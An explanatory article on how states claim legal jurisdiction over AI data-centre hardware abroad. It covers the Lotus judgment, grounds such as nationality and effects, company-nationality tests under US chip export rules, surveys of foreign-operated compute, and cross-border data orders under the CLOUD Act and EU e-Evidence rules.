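# Jurisdiction over AI compute abroad: how states claim control of hardware outside their territory, and what the precedents show

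## What jurisdiction means when a data centre belongs to several countries at once

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to make rules, decide cases and compel people to obey. International law limits that power because a government that applies its rules to a person or a machine in another country affects the authority of the government there. Much of the older law on jurisdiction developed around crimes, ships and cartels, but it now also governs data centres, the buildings full of servers in which companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

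The hardware in a data centre often has ties to several countries. In a hypothetical example, a cluster of 2,000 B200 chips, an AI processor from the US company Nvidia, is in Johor, Malaysia. A Malaysian company owns the building, and a Singapore company owns the servers. The operator, a US cloud firm, runs the servers and rents their computing power, or "compute", to the tenant, a subsidiary of a company headquartered in China. Malaysia is the host state, meaning the state where the hardware is located. The United States, Singapore and China are possible claiming states, meaning states that assert power over hardware outside their territory.

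Policy researchers care where such clusters are because hardware is easier to observe and restrict than data or algorithms. A regulator could, for instance, require checks when a customer's code and data reach a data centre. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, argue that states can regulate more easily when the hardware is on their own soil, since enforcing a law on machines abroad is difficult and other states may contest it. In October 2023 they found sites of six large cloud providers in only 39 countries, and AI chips in 30 of those. Malaysia had one such site, with no chip newer than a 2017 model among the types they tracked. The count left out private clusters and is now old, but a government with little AI hardware at home still has to seek authority over hardware abroad if it wants to influence how compute is used.

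### Three powers with different reach

Lawyers divide jurisdiction into three powers because different rules apply to each (Ryngaert 2021, *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*). Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make law apply to persons, things or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to subject persons or things to a state's courts. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel compliance by official acts such as search, arrest or seizure. In the Johor case, the US Congress would prescribe if it forbade US cloud firms to rent large clusters to certain customers. A court in California would adjudicate if it heard a case against the operator for breaking that law. Federal agents would enforce if they entered the building in Johor and seized the servers.

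States can prescribe law for conduct abroad far more easily than they can enforce it there. A statute passed in Washington has no physical effect in Johor until somebody acts on it, and several legislatures can regulate the same server at once. Foreign agents who search a data centre in Johor, however, take over a task that belongs to the Malaysian police. The fourth *Restatement* of US foreign relations law (American Law Institute, 2018) sets out the rule that a state may not enforce law on another state's territory without that state's consent. (The institute is a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars whose summaries of the law are not binding but carry weight with courts.) Enforcement includes serving compulsory process, taking witness statements and conducting an administrative investigation, as well as using force, so foreign officials who inspected a server hall without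 Malaysia's consent could break the rule even if they never touched a machine.

A state can consent case by case to foreign police acting on its territory. Indonesia let foreign police investigate the Bali bombings of 2002, and Germany let British officers deal with football hooligans during the 2006 World Cup. Acting without consent wrongs the host state, but does not necessarily invalidate what follows. After Adolf Eichmann's abduction from Argentina in 1960, Argentina complained to the UN Security Council, which asked Israel to make appropriate reparation. Israel still tried Eichmann, and Argentina dropped its claim.

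For compute, the most useful tool is probably a court order issued at home. If a US court orders the operator to produce records held in Johor, the court acts in the United States. It enforces the order in Malaysia only if US officials go there to carry it out. Other states may object, but according to the *Restatement*, international law does not prohibit such an order. The appeal papers in *Petersen Energia Inversora, S.A.U. v. Argentine Republic* (2025) show how far a judge may try to extend this power. In June 2025 Judge Loretta Preska ordered Argentina to move its 51% stake in the oil company YPF from a depository in Argentina to an account in New York, where creditors with an unpaid judgment of about $16.1 billion could collect it. She relied on the court's power over Argentina as a party to the case and sent no officials there. Argentina appealed.

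International law's limits on the courts themselves are less settled. The fourth *Restatement* says that, immunities aside, customary international law (the law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding) generally sets no limits on jurisdiction to adjudicate. The 1987 *Restatement* took a different view. Ryngaert partly agrees with the 1987 version, arguing that a court that hears a case with hardly any link to its country can intrude on another state as much as a legislature can. He mentions courts that accept a case merely because the defendant was handed the papers during a short visit. Courts can also adjudicate without prescribing. Dutch judges, for example, have heard claims against Shell over oil spills in Nigeria and applied Nigerian law. A US court could likewise hear a claim about an accident in the Johor building and decide it under Malaysian law.

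A state may enforce its own law only if it had the power to prescribe that law. On its own territory, it may also enforce other states' law, as it does when it extradites a suspect or executes a foreign judgment. If Malaysian law allowed it, Malaysian officers could therefore act in Johor at another government's request, even where that government's own officers could not.

### The Lotus judgment

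The classic statement of the difference between prescribing law and enforcing it comes from a case about a collision at sea. Just before midnight on 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer Lotus ran into the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt on the high seas, a few miles off Cape Sigri in the Aegean. The collier sank and eight Turkish nationals died. The Lotus picked up ten survivors and sailed on to Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities asked Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, to come ashore and give evidence, and then arrested him. A Turkish criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds. The Turkish captain, who was charged with manslaughter alongside him, received a slightly heavier penalty.

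France protested, and the two governments agreed to take the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law that gave it jurisdiction, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule prohibited it.

The Court accepted Turkey's view and laid down two propositions. First, a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a rule permits it. Second, when a state legislates or holds trials at home, international law leaves it "a wide measure of discretion" to extend its laws and the jurisdiction of its courts to persons, property and acts abroad, subject only to specific prohibitions. Turkey's conduct was consistent with both, since it had waited to arrest Demons until he was in a Turkish port.

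The Court's decision did not depend on the full breadth of its broad statement. The Court reasoned that the deaths had occurred on a Turkish ship, which it likened to Turkish territory, and it knew of no rule that forbade a state to prosecute an offence whose effects occurred there. It expressly left open whether the victims' nationality would have been enough by itself. Law Help BD's *Lotus Case (France V Turkey, PCIJ 1927)* records that Turkey had not acted in conflict with international law, so the Court did not need to decide whether Demons was owed compensation.

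The strict statement still stands, and the fourth *Restatement* quotes it as the basis of the rule on enforcement. The broad one now applies less widely. States reversed the result on collisions by treaty, and article 97 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea now reserves such prosecutions to the ship's flag state or the accused officer's state of nationality. More generally, the fourth *Restatement* requires "a genuine connection" between a state that prescribes law and the subject it regulates. In practice, the claiming state now has to point to a link, whereas under the Lotus approach the objecting state had to find a prohibition.

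It is unclear how strong the link must be. Ryngaert regrets that the drafters did not define it further, and asks whether a dollar payment that merely clears through a US bank account connects a foreign deal to the United States. He has argued elsewhere that it does not. The same doubt would apply to a US claim to regulate the Johor tenant only because it pays its rent in dollars.

There is also no accepted rule for choosing between two states that both have a genuine connection. The 1987 *Restatement* said that a state must not apply its law where this would be unreasonable, and it told courts to weigh the interests of the countries involved. The fourth edition found too little state practice to support such a duty and kept reasonableness only as a way for US courts to interpret US statutes. Ryngaert accepts this reading of the practice but thinks that courts can derive a similar limit from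 older principles such as non-intervention, proportionality and the ban on abuse of rights. That limit has been weak so far. In 1993 the US Supreme Court applied US antitrust law to British reinsurance companies even though Britain already regulated them.

### The accepted grounds for a claim

States use extraterritorial jurisdiction more than they once did. The United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014), a text from the 2006 yearbook of its International Law Commission, attributes this partly to cross-border travel and the growth of multinational companies. The *Restatement (Third)* (1987) gives an account of the main grounds for jurisdiction that is still useful, though the fourth edition has replaced it.

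Territory is the simplest basis for jurisdiction. A state may regulate conduct that takes place wholly or in substantial part within its borders, and interests in things located there. Malaysia can set rules on safety, electricity use or the training of AI models for every machine in Johor, whoever owns it.

The effects principle covers conduct abroad that has, or is meant to have, a substantial effect at home. If somebody used the Johor chips to run an automated fraud against bank customers in Australia, Australia could apply its criminal law to the people behind it. Antitrust authorities have relied on this principle for decades.

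Under the nationality principle a state may regulate its own nationals, including its companies, wherever they act. The United States can prohibit a US cloud firm from serving a given customer in Johor as well as in Ohio. Deciding a company's nationality is difficult because some laws base it on where the company is incorporated and others on who owns it.

The protective principle lets a state claim jurisdiction over foreigners abroad whose conduct threatens its security or a small class of its other interests. A government could invoke it against a foreign group that rented chips overseas to break into its military networks, even if the attack failed. The principle is easy to stretch because governments can describe much of AI development as a security matter.

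A ship on the high seas falls under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, and a space object falls under that of the state that registered it. These rules would apply to a barge full of servers outside all territorial waters, or to a data centre in orbit. On the high seas, only the flag state may enforce criminal law on board, with exceptions such as piracy.

A state can also agree by treaty to let another state enforce the law on its territory. Some members of the European Union let one another's police continue a hot pursuit across the border. A 2004 maritime agreement between the United States and the Bahamas lets officers of one country enter the other's territorial sea in certain circumstances to pursue suspected drug smugglers. Two countries could similarly agree to let inspectors from one visit listed data centres in the other.

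Lawyers recognise two more grounds, harm to a state's nationals abroad and universal jurisdiction over crimes such as piracy and torture, but neither has much to do with the ordinary running of a data centre.

### Ownership is a different thing

None of these grounds is ownership. The Singapore company that owns the Johor servers has property rights, and it has them under Malaysian law: it can sell the machines, lease them out, or sue in a Malaysian court if somebody takes them. It does not carry Singapore's governmental power into the building. Singapore's police gain no right to enter because a Singapore company holds the title, and the same would be true if Singapore's government had bought the servers itself. (State immunity might then limit what Malaysian courts and officials could do with them, which is a shield and not a power to govern.)

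Ownership affects jurisdiction indirectly, because a state can tell its own nationals what to do with their property abroad. Singapore, for example, can give such orders to a Singaporean company that owns a data centre in another country.

The United States has complete jurisdiction and control over the land it leases for its naval base at Guantánamo Bay because Cuba granted it those powers by treaty, while keeping ultimate sovereignty. An ordinary commercial lease of a data centre would give a foreign tenant floor space but no such powers.

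### The objection from self-determination

Extraterritorial jurisdiction lets a government make rules for people who had no vote in choosing it. The legal scholar Evan Criddle has argued in the *American Journal of International Law* that much of the practice is unlawful for that reason. Treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protect every people's right to self-determination, and in his view a people loses part of that right when a foreign legislature makes its laws. He objects to laws that reach foreigners abroad on the basis of effects within the state, harm to its nationals or the state's own protection. He does not object to claims based on territory or nationality, or to universal jurisdiction where it enforces rules that states must accept anyway. His objection holds even if the claiming state never sends an officer across the border, since people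 abroad may still feel bound to obey.

The usual reply is that the people harmed also have a right to self-determination. *Extraterritoriality and Self-Determination*, a response to Criddle on the Transnational Litigation Blog, gives the example of foreign hackers who impair a people's ability to govern itself by interfering with an election. A law against them protects that ability. The response also argues that customary law rests mainly on what states do, and states have long legislated on each of the grounds that Criddle attacks, so a general principle drawn from decolonisation cannot simply override them. *Extraterritoriality, Climate Change, and National Security* (Ireland-Piper, 2026) has since defended extraterritorial laws with an argument that starts from climate change.

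The reply describes today's law better than the objection does. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about power, because a state with a large market can make foreign companies obey its laws, which a small state usually cannot do. In the Johor case, the objection would not apply to US rules for the US operator. It would apply fully to a US rule, based on feared effects in the United States, that governed what the Singapore owner did with servers in Malaysia.

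### The layers of a cluster, and who could claim what

Lehdonvirta and colleagues divide the compute supply chain into four steps: designing the chips, making them, installing them to provide compute, and using that compute. Questions of jurisdiction require dividing the last two steps further, because different companies control different things inside one building. The building's owner can lock the doors and cut the power. The servers' owner can sell them or, if its contracts allow, remove them. The operator keeps the billing records and can use its administrator access to suspend an account. The tenant decides what the chips compute. Nvidia designed the chips but has no part in renting them out.

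| Layer | In the Johor case | Possible claims |
|---|---|---|
| Land and building | Malaysian soil, Malaysian owner | Malaysia: territory, and nationality of the owner |
| Servers | Property of a Singapore company | Malaysia: territory. Singapore: nationality of the owner |
| Chip design | Nvidia, a US company | United States: export rules that follow US technology abroad |
| Operator | US cloud firm | Malaysia: territory. United States: nationality |
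| Tenant | Subsidiary of a group with headquarters in China | Malaysia: territory, for what the tenant does there. China: nationality of the parent, and perhaps of the subsidiary. The subsidiary's state of incorporation: nationality |
| Data and AI models | The tenant's code, models and customer data | Malaysia: territory. The tenant's home state: nationality. States where the models do harm: effects |

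The US claim through chip design is unusual among those in the table. A chip has no nationality, as a person or company does, so the United States needs some other ground for regulating a B200 that a Singaporean company owns in Malaysia.

Only Malaysia has all three powers at the site. It can legislate for the cluster, hear cases about it and send in its police. Each of the other states can make law for the companies connected to it, try them in its own courts and seize any assets they hold on its territory. Singapore could order the owner to withdraw the servers. The United States could order the operator to suspend the tenant or hand over its records. China could order the parent company to keep its subsidiary's data from the Americans, and Malaysia could forbid the operator to comply with the American order. All four states might have a genuine connection to the cluster, and the operator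 might be unable to obey one government without breaking the law of another.

These claims can also change while the hardware stays where it is. If the US firm handed the operation to a Malaysian company, the United States would lose its claim based on the operator's nationality but keep the one based on its export rules.

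## Finding out who owns, runs and uses a cluster abroad

A government that wants to rely on any of these claims has to identify the companies that own, run and use the cluster and show which country each one belongs to. A regulator may start with little more than an address and an electricity connection. Even when the companies are known, different tests of nationality can assign the same company to different countries.

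### Four tests of a company's nationality

The simplest test of a company's nationality is its place of incorporation, the country under whose law it was set up. The International Court of Justice relied on this test in *Barcelona Traction* (1970). The company supplied electricity in Catalonia but was incorporated in Toronto. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and Belgium later sued Spain over the losses of Belgian shareholders, who Belgium said held most of the shares. The Court rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one. It held that Spain's measures had affected the company's rights, so the right to complain belonged to the company's own state, Canada. The Court noted that the company also kept its registered office, accounts and share register there. It recognized that some states look at the place of management or at who owns the shares, but found that no such test had won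 general acceptance.

*Barcelona Traction* concerned diplomatic protection, a state's right to bring an international claim for harm to its nationals. The Court did not decide which states may regulate a company. The 1987 *Restatement* took a similar position on regulation. It said a state should not ordinarily regulate a foreign corporation just because the state's nationals own or control it, but it allowed exceptions.

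A second test is the location of the company's headquarters, where its managers run it. This test is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, but managers can move. The AI company Manus, for example, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025.

Majority ownership is one form of the control test, which assigns a company to the state of those who own or direct it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most US export controls, adopted a version in September 2025 for its Entity List, a list of organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. Until then BIS had to list subsidiaries by name. It listed China's Inspur Group in March 2023 and took two more years to add six of the group's subsidiaries. The new rule covered any company in which listed parties held at least 50%. According to the risk-data firm Kharon, the rule counts both direct and indirect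 stakes and adds together the stakes of several listed owners. It would therefore cover a cloud firm owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027.

US chip rules mostly depend on where a company's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this applies even when the recipient is somewhere else, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. The requirement stayed in force when BIS stopped enforcing a broader chip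 rule in 2025 because it was older than that rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Some exporters had been unsure whether it still applied. Since 19 November 2026 the same test has also applied to customers who only rent computing power from a data centre.

Adding detail to the Johor example shows how far the tests can diverge. Suppose a Malaysian family owns the company that holds the building, and a Japanese telecoms group owns 60% of the Singapore company that owns the servers. The US cloud firm runs the site through a subsidiary incorporated in Malaysia and managed from Kuala Lumpur. The tenant is registered and managed in Singapore, but belongs to a holding company that is registered in the Cayman Islands and has its head office in Shenzhen and thousands of small shareholders.

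| Company | Incorporation | Headquarters | Majority owner | Headquarters of ultimate parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building owner | Malaysia | Malaysia | Malaysia | Malaysia |
| Server owner | Singapore | Singapore | Japan | Japan |
| Operator's subsidiary | Malaysia | Malaysia | United States | United States |
| Tenant | Singapore | Singapore | Cayman Islands | China |

Only the ultimate-parent test connects the tenant to China. Under the incorporation test, the United States has no link to the company that runs the site, but it can still give orders to that company's US parent. Japan, which had no part in the original example, may now have a claim through the server owner.

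Under the ultimate-parent test, the US claim still rests on the chips' American technology. The location of the parent's headquarters only determines who may not have the chips, and does not make the tenant subject to US law as a US national would be. The test can also work in a company's favour. The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exemption for buyers and users whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, which the operator's Malaysian subsidiary could use.

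Other governments apply ownership tests to keep foreign jurisdiction out. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* reports that some now require local investors to own a majority of the cloud provider. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* says the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers of European ownership standards, depending on how sensitive the infrastructure is.

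### How many foreign data centres have a US operator

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to count how often data centres outside the United States are tied to a foreign government through their operator. They searched for projects in 193 countries and found 775 in 123 of those countries. For each country, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about "sovereign" data centres, supercomputers and clouds. Where the answer was unclear, they used Google and trade databases. A script helped extract details from the web pages they found, and people checked the entries. The sample includes sites that companies or governments had only announced.

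A firm counted as the operator if it ran the site or supplied cloud services there. The team started from a list of well-known firms, grouped by headquarters location, and checked whether each had done more than provide money or equipment. A Malaysian subsidiary of Microsoft would therefore count as American. If operators were classified strictly by where they were incorporated, the US share would be much smaller.

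Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so Richardson and colleagues used the money invested as a proxy for compute. They recorded investments totaling $360 billion.

| Measure | US operator | Chinese operator | Domestic operator | Other foreign operator | No operator identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 18% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 53% |
| Investment | 48% | 5% | 11% | 0% | 36% |
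| AI projects | 27% | 6% | 16% | 1% | 48% |
| AI investment | 56% | 0% | 19% | 0% | 25% |

(The published figures do not all add up to 100%, and "domestic" here leaves out Chinese firms in China.)

US firms run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects account for almost half of the investment. The paper puts the foreign-operated share of investment at about 53% by adding the US and Chinese shares. That is slightly too high, because most of the Chinese firms' investment is in China, where they are domestic operators. Counting that investment as domestic lowers the foreign share to about 49%.

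The missing operators matter more, because US firms' share of investment could be anywhere from 48%, if they run none of the unattributed sites, to 84%, if they run all of them. Among sites with a known operator, their share is about 75%. Applying that figure to the rest would be risky, since a press release is more likely to mention Amazon or Microsoft than a little-known local company, and some planned sites may not have an operator yet.

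Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim some jurisdiction over 76% of the world's compute. They take a figure from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that puts 54% of capacity on US soil, and add the US-operated share of the remainder: 54% + (46% × 48%) ≈ 76%. The Synergy figure covers only hyperscale data centres, the very large sites of the biggest cloud and internet companies. The sample also has poor coverage of China, which discloses little and where US operators are probably rare. If China held a third of the capacity outside the United States, with no US operators, and the 48% applied everywhere else, the total would fall to about 69%. If US firms ran every unattributed site, the estimate would instead rise to about 93%. The United States very probably has a link to most of the world's compute, but these data can't establish the exact share.

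Investment is also only a rough measure of computing power. Land, labour and power connections cost more in some countries than in others, large buyers get discounts, and money spent on ordinary storage buys no AI chips. About 12% of the projects, and 30% of those in Malaysia, had been delayed, cancelled or otherwise seriously set back, so some of the investment in the sample may never have paid for working machines. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, so the sample leaves out two years of heavy construction.

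The study found that US companies had some role, as operator, owner, funder or hardware supplier, in projects worth 68% of all investment and 93% of AI investment. Every AI project with information about its graphics processing units (GPUs), the usual kind of AI chip, used US designs. South Korea, South Africa, Taiwan and India had large projects with no known US or Chinese operator. For those projects, the US government would probably have to rely on its chip rules.

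### Where the chips are, and whose they are

The 2023 census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues began with where chips were located. They used the six providers' websites and customer menus to record which chips a customer could rent in each "region", a group of connected data centres near a named city. Of 187 regions, 101 offered AI chips, including 27 in China and 22 in the United States. The census counted each region equally, however many chips it held. The team also interviewed ten experts, including three from large cloud companies, but none was willing or able to say how many chips a region held. They generally agreed that US regions were likely to be larger, so the count probably understates US capacity.

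*AI Compute Sovereignty*, a later paper by the same researchers (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), adds the home countries of the cloud company and the chip maker to the measure of how much AI compute is on a country's territory. At Johor, the territory would be Malaysian, and the cloud company and chip maker would both be American. Their census of nine providers found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, and 24 of those countries had chips suited to training AI models, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI regions run by a domestic provider from the sample. Nvidia designed most of the chips.

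The nine providers cover about 70% of the market, so the census misses many local firms. One is the Malaysian group YTL, whose AI cloud in Johor uses Nvidia systems, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) records. If YTL owns and runs that cloud without foreign partners, the United States can reach it through the chips but not through the operator. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, now automates a similar count by querying the providers' own systems. The OECD's *AI compute* lists Huawei, Oracle and the US cloud firm CoreWeave among the companies still to be added, and it cannot show quantities either.

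The more recent *Hyperscalers control most compute*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI does not break this down by location, so the estimate cannot replace the 48% figure for sites abroad. It suggests, however, that US companies' share of ownership has grown since Richardson and colleagues finished collecting data.

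*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Washington think tank CNAS with data to June 2026, covers 185 government-backed AI projects. More than three-fifths have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve a US company, so about half of all the projects have a known US partner. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% after April 2026, though some of these projects may have undisclosed partners.

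A cloud called "sovereign" can still involve foreign companies. One example in the index is the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, which has more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. A government department sponsors and owns it, the local companies Core42 and G42 provide the underlying infrastructure, and the US company Oracle operates it. The United States therefore has links to the cloud through both its operator and its chips.

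### How the link is hidden or lost

A shell company, which is registered but does little business of its own, can hide the real owner of a cluster. A buyer could register a firm in Singapore, appoint a local director and pay for servers through it. The company register would correctly list a Singapore company, so an investigator applying the ultimate-parent test would have to trace the shareholders, perhaps through several countries with private registers. A group can also stay below a 50% threshold by taking 49% of the shares and a contractual right to choose the managers. Kharon notes that BIS's suspended ownership rule addressed this by treating a large minority stake or shared leadership as a warning sign that calls for further checks.

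The nationality of a joint venture is often uncertain even when its owners are known. If a Chinese and a Malaysian company each own half of a cluster, neither has a majority. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that outside investors or developers may jointly own some of the compute it assigns to a technology company, often through a special purpose vehicle (a company set up for a single project). This is true of some of the data centres of Elon Musk's xAI. Lenders may also hold the hardware as security, so a default could transfer it to an owner from another country.

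In colocation, a data centre company rents space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. The company can switch off a rack, but it usually has no access to the machines and may not know what they compute. This slightly weakens the 775-project study, because its list of default operators includes Equinix, a US firm whose main business is colocation. An order to Equinix would cover the building and the lease, but might not cover anything inside the servers.

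When compute is resold, the customer who pays the operator is not the one using it. Microsoft rents compute from smaller cloud firms and rents it out to its own customers, according to Epoch AI. The Johor tenant could do the same with 500 of its 2,000 chips. The operator's invoices would still show one tenant, and only the tenant's records would identify the new user. Ownership data would not help, since most leading AI developers rent the chips they use.

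Tenants can also split their work between sites. The November 2026 rule applies when a data centre provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to customers that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China. TPP is a US measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the operation. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the threshold is roughly 333 chips, and the whole Johor cluster comes to 72 million. A tenant that rented 300 B200s at each of seven sites would be below the threshold at each. To prevent this, the rule adds up "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. Seven unconnected sites would apparently not be added together. They would be poorly suited to training one large model, but they could run finished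 models or separate experiments. If seven different operators owned the sites, none would see the tenant's total.

### Records that reveal the link

Most of these arrangements leave a trail, but the documents are in different hands and often in different countries.

| Record | What it can reveal | Who can demand it |
|---|---|---|
| Land title, building permit, power contract | Building owner, size of the site | Host state |
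| Company and ownership registers | Directors, shareholders, people in control | State of incorporation |
| Export and customs declarations | Seller, buyer, declared final recipient | Exporting state, host state |
| Chip and server makers' sales and support records | First buyer, serial numbers, sometimes the site | Home state of the manufacturer |
| Colocation leases, cloud contracts and invoices | Server owner, tenant, number of chips rented | Host state, home state of the company that holds them |
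| Operators' and resellers' usage logs | Which account used which chips, and when | Host state, home state of the operator or reseller |
| Bank records | Who pays | State where the bank does business |
| Annual reports and loan documents | Joint-venture partners, lenders' rights | Anyone, if published; otherwise courts and regulators |

A state outside the last column can ask one inside it for help, but an answer may take months or never come. Ownership registers are less useful than they sound. Singapore and Malaysia require companies to report the people who control them, but Singapore does not make its register public, and in 2025 the United States dropped a similar requirement for companies formed there.

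Power records are hard to disguise. A B200 draws about one kilowatt, so 2,000 of them draw two megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre needs roughly twice the power of its chips, which brings the total to four. A Malaysian utility supplying that much to a supposedly ordinary office building has reason to look closer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* likewise estimates OpenAI's compute from the electric capacity that the company disclosed. Electricity use shows the size of a cluster but not who the tenant is.

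The United States can collect some of this information before the chips leave. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires applicants for certain chip licences to list remote users in China and seven other places, along with users whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The recipient is also expected to check its customers. But the list only covers users at the time of the application. To learn who is using the Johor chips two years later, the US government would need the operator's current records, and the tenant's too if it has rented the chips to others.

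## Giving orders to the company that runs the hardware

To get the operator's current records from Johor, US officials would most likely order its US parent company to produce them. Governments most often act on hardware abroad through a company that has staff, money or customers within their borders. They may order the company to hand over data or forbid it to serve a particular customer.

Refusing such an order can be expensive. In the early 1980s a federal court in Florida ordered the Canadian Bank of Nova Scotia to produce records from its branch in the Cayman Islands, where bank secrecy law restricted their disclosure. The bank was slow to comply, and the court fined it $25,000 a day, for a total of more than $1.8 million.

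### The Microsoft Ireland case

In 2013, US agents investigating drug trafficking obtained a warrant requiring Microsoft to disclose everything associated with a customer's email account. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but asked the court to quash the warrant for the emails, which were in its Dublin data centre (Justia, *United States v. Microsoft Corp*, 2018), although its staff could have copied them from the United States.

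The two sides disagreed about where the search would take place. The government compared the warrant to a subpoena, which requires people to hand over documents they control, wherever they keep them. Microsoft replied that copying the data from a server in Dublin would mean carrying out a US search on Irish soil. The lower court sided with the government and held Microsoft in contempt. Ireland told the appeal court that it would consider a request under its legal assistance treaty with the United States as quickly as possible.

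The federal appeals court in New York reversed that decision in 2016. Carney's opinion in *Microsoft v. U.S.* was based on what Congress intended when it passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986. US courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the judges found no such indication. They did not hold that international law forbids such an order, so Congress was free to change the result.

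Congress did so in March 2018, a few weeks after the Supreme Court heard the government's appeal. The government then obtained a new warrant under the new law. In *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court found that nothing was left to decide. It set aside the appeals judgment and ordered the lower courts to cancel the contempt finding and dismiss the case. The Court never ruled on whether the original warrant was lawful.

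### How an order works under the CLOUD Act

The US *CLOUD Act* (2018) requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The Act does not define control. US courts usually ask whether a company has the legal right to obtain the material or, in some courts, the practical ability to do so.

The duty applies to providers of electronic communications, such as email, and to providers of a "remote computing service", meaning computer storage or processing offered to the public. A US cloud firm that rents out chips in Johor to any paying customer very probably belongs in the second group. A company that uses a cluster only for its own research would not, and the government would need an ordinary subpoena or search warrant for its records.

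Investigators still need a warrant, based on probable cause of a crime, to obtain the contents of a customer's files. Usage logs still require a court order based on specific facts, and a customer's name and payment details require a subpoena. Daskal (2026), in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act*, stresses that the Act changed neither these standards nor the process, and argues that critics have mistaken it for a new surveillance power. She is right about the text, but the practical change for foreign customers is large because storing data in Dublin is no longer a defence in New York.

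The statute gives providers only narrow grounds to object because of foreign law. Within 14 days, a provider may ask the court to modify or quash the order if it reasonably believes that the customer is not a US person and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". To qualify, a government must have an agreement with the United States under the Act and offer providers similar rights to object. The court then weighs, among other things, the interests of both governments, the penalties the provider faces, its ties to the United States, the importance of the evidence and the chance of getting it in time in a less harmful way. Meanwhile, the provider must preserve the data but usually need not hand it over.

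This route covers only the contents of communications. For billing records, and for any country without an agreement, the provider has to rely on the older case law on comity, the respect courts give to foreign states' laws and interests. The Act expressly left that case law unchanged.

The United States has agreements with only two countries, the United Kingdom and Australia, which took effect in 2022 and 2024 respectively, as Lawfare records. Daskal describes the talks with Canada and the EU as stalled. An agreement lets the foreign government send its own orders directly to US providers and removes the US legal bar to answering them. The orders must concern serious crime and name a specific person, account or device, and they may not target people in the United States or US persons anywhere. A court or other independent authority must be able to review them. The foreign government must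 also lift any prohibition of its own that would stop providers from answering US orders.

Britain made more than 20,000 requests under its agreement in two years, overwhelmingly for interception rather than stored data, according to US Justice Department figures cited by BSIA (2026), the Balsillie School of International Affairs in Canada. BSIA presents this as large-scale surveillance and wants Canada to suspend its own talks. Direct orders can therefore work in volume when both governments have agreed to them. They would be less useful to a regulator who wanted a list of every large AI tenant, because each order must name a target and concern a serious crime.

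### What Microsoft admitted in Paris

On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. A senator asked him for a guarantee covering data that Microsoft held through UGAP, the body that buys for French schools, town halls and other public offices. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, Carniaux could not guarantee that the company would never pass this data to the US government without the French authorities' agreement.

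ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes Microsoft's position that it provides the data if compelled. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that Carniaux also said the company resists unfounded requests and that no such order had so far affected a European company. He therefore conceded that a transfer was legally possible but did not disclose one. His answer was predictable from the 2018 Act, but it carried weight in France because Microsoft had spent years advertising data centres on European soil.

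### European orders that cross borders

The EU gained a similar tool when its e-Evidence rules took effect on 18 August 2026. *EU e-Evidence* (Judge-Raza, 2026) calls them a major change in how European authorities obtain evidence across borders. A French prosecutor, for example, can send a binding order to a provider's office in Ireland without first asking an Irish court. The provider normally has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency, and can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover if it doesn't comply. Ireland receives notice of most orders for content and can refuse them on limited grounds.

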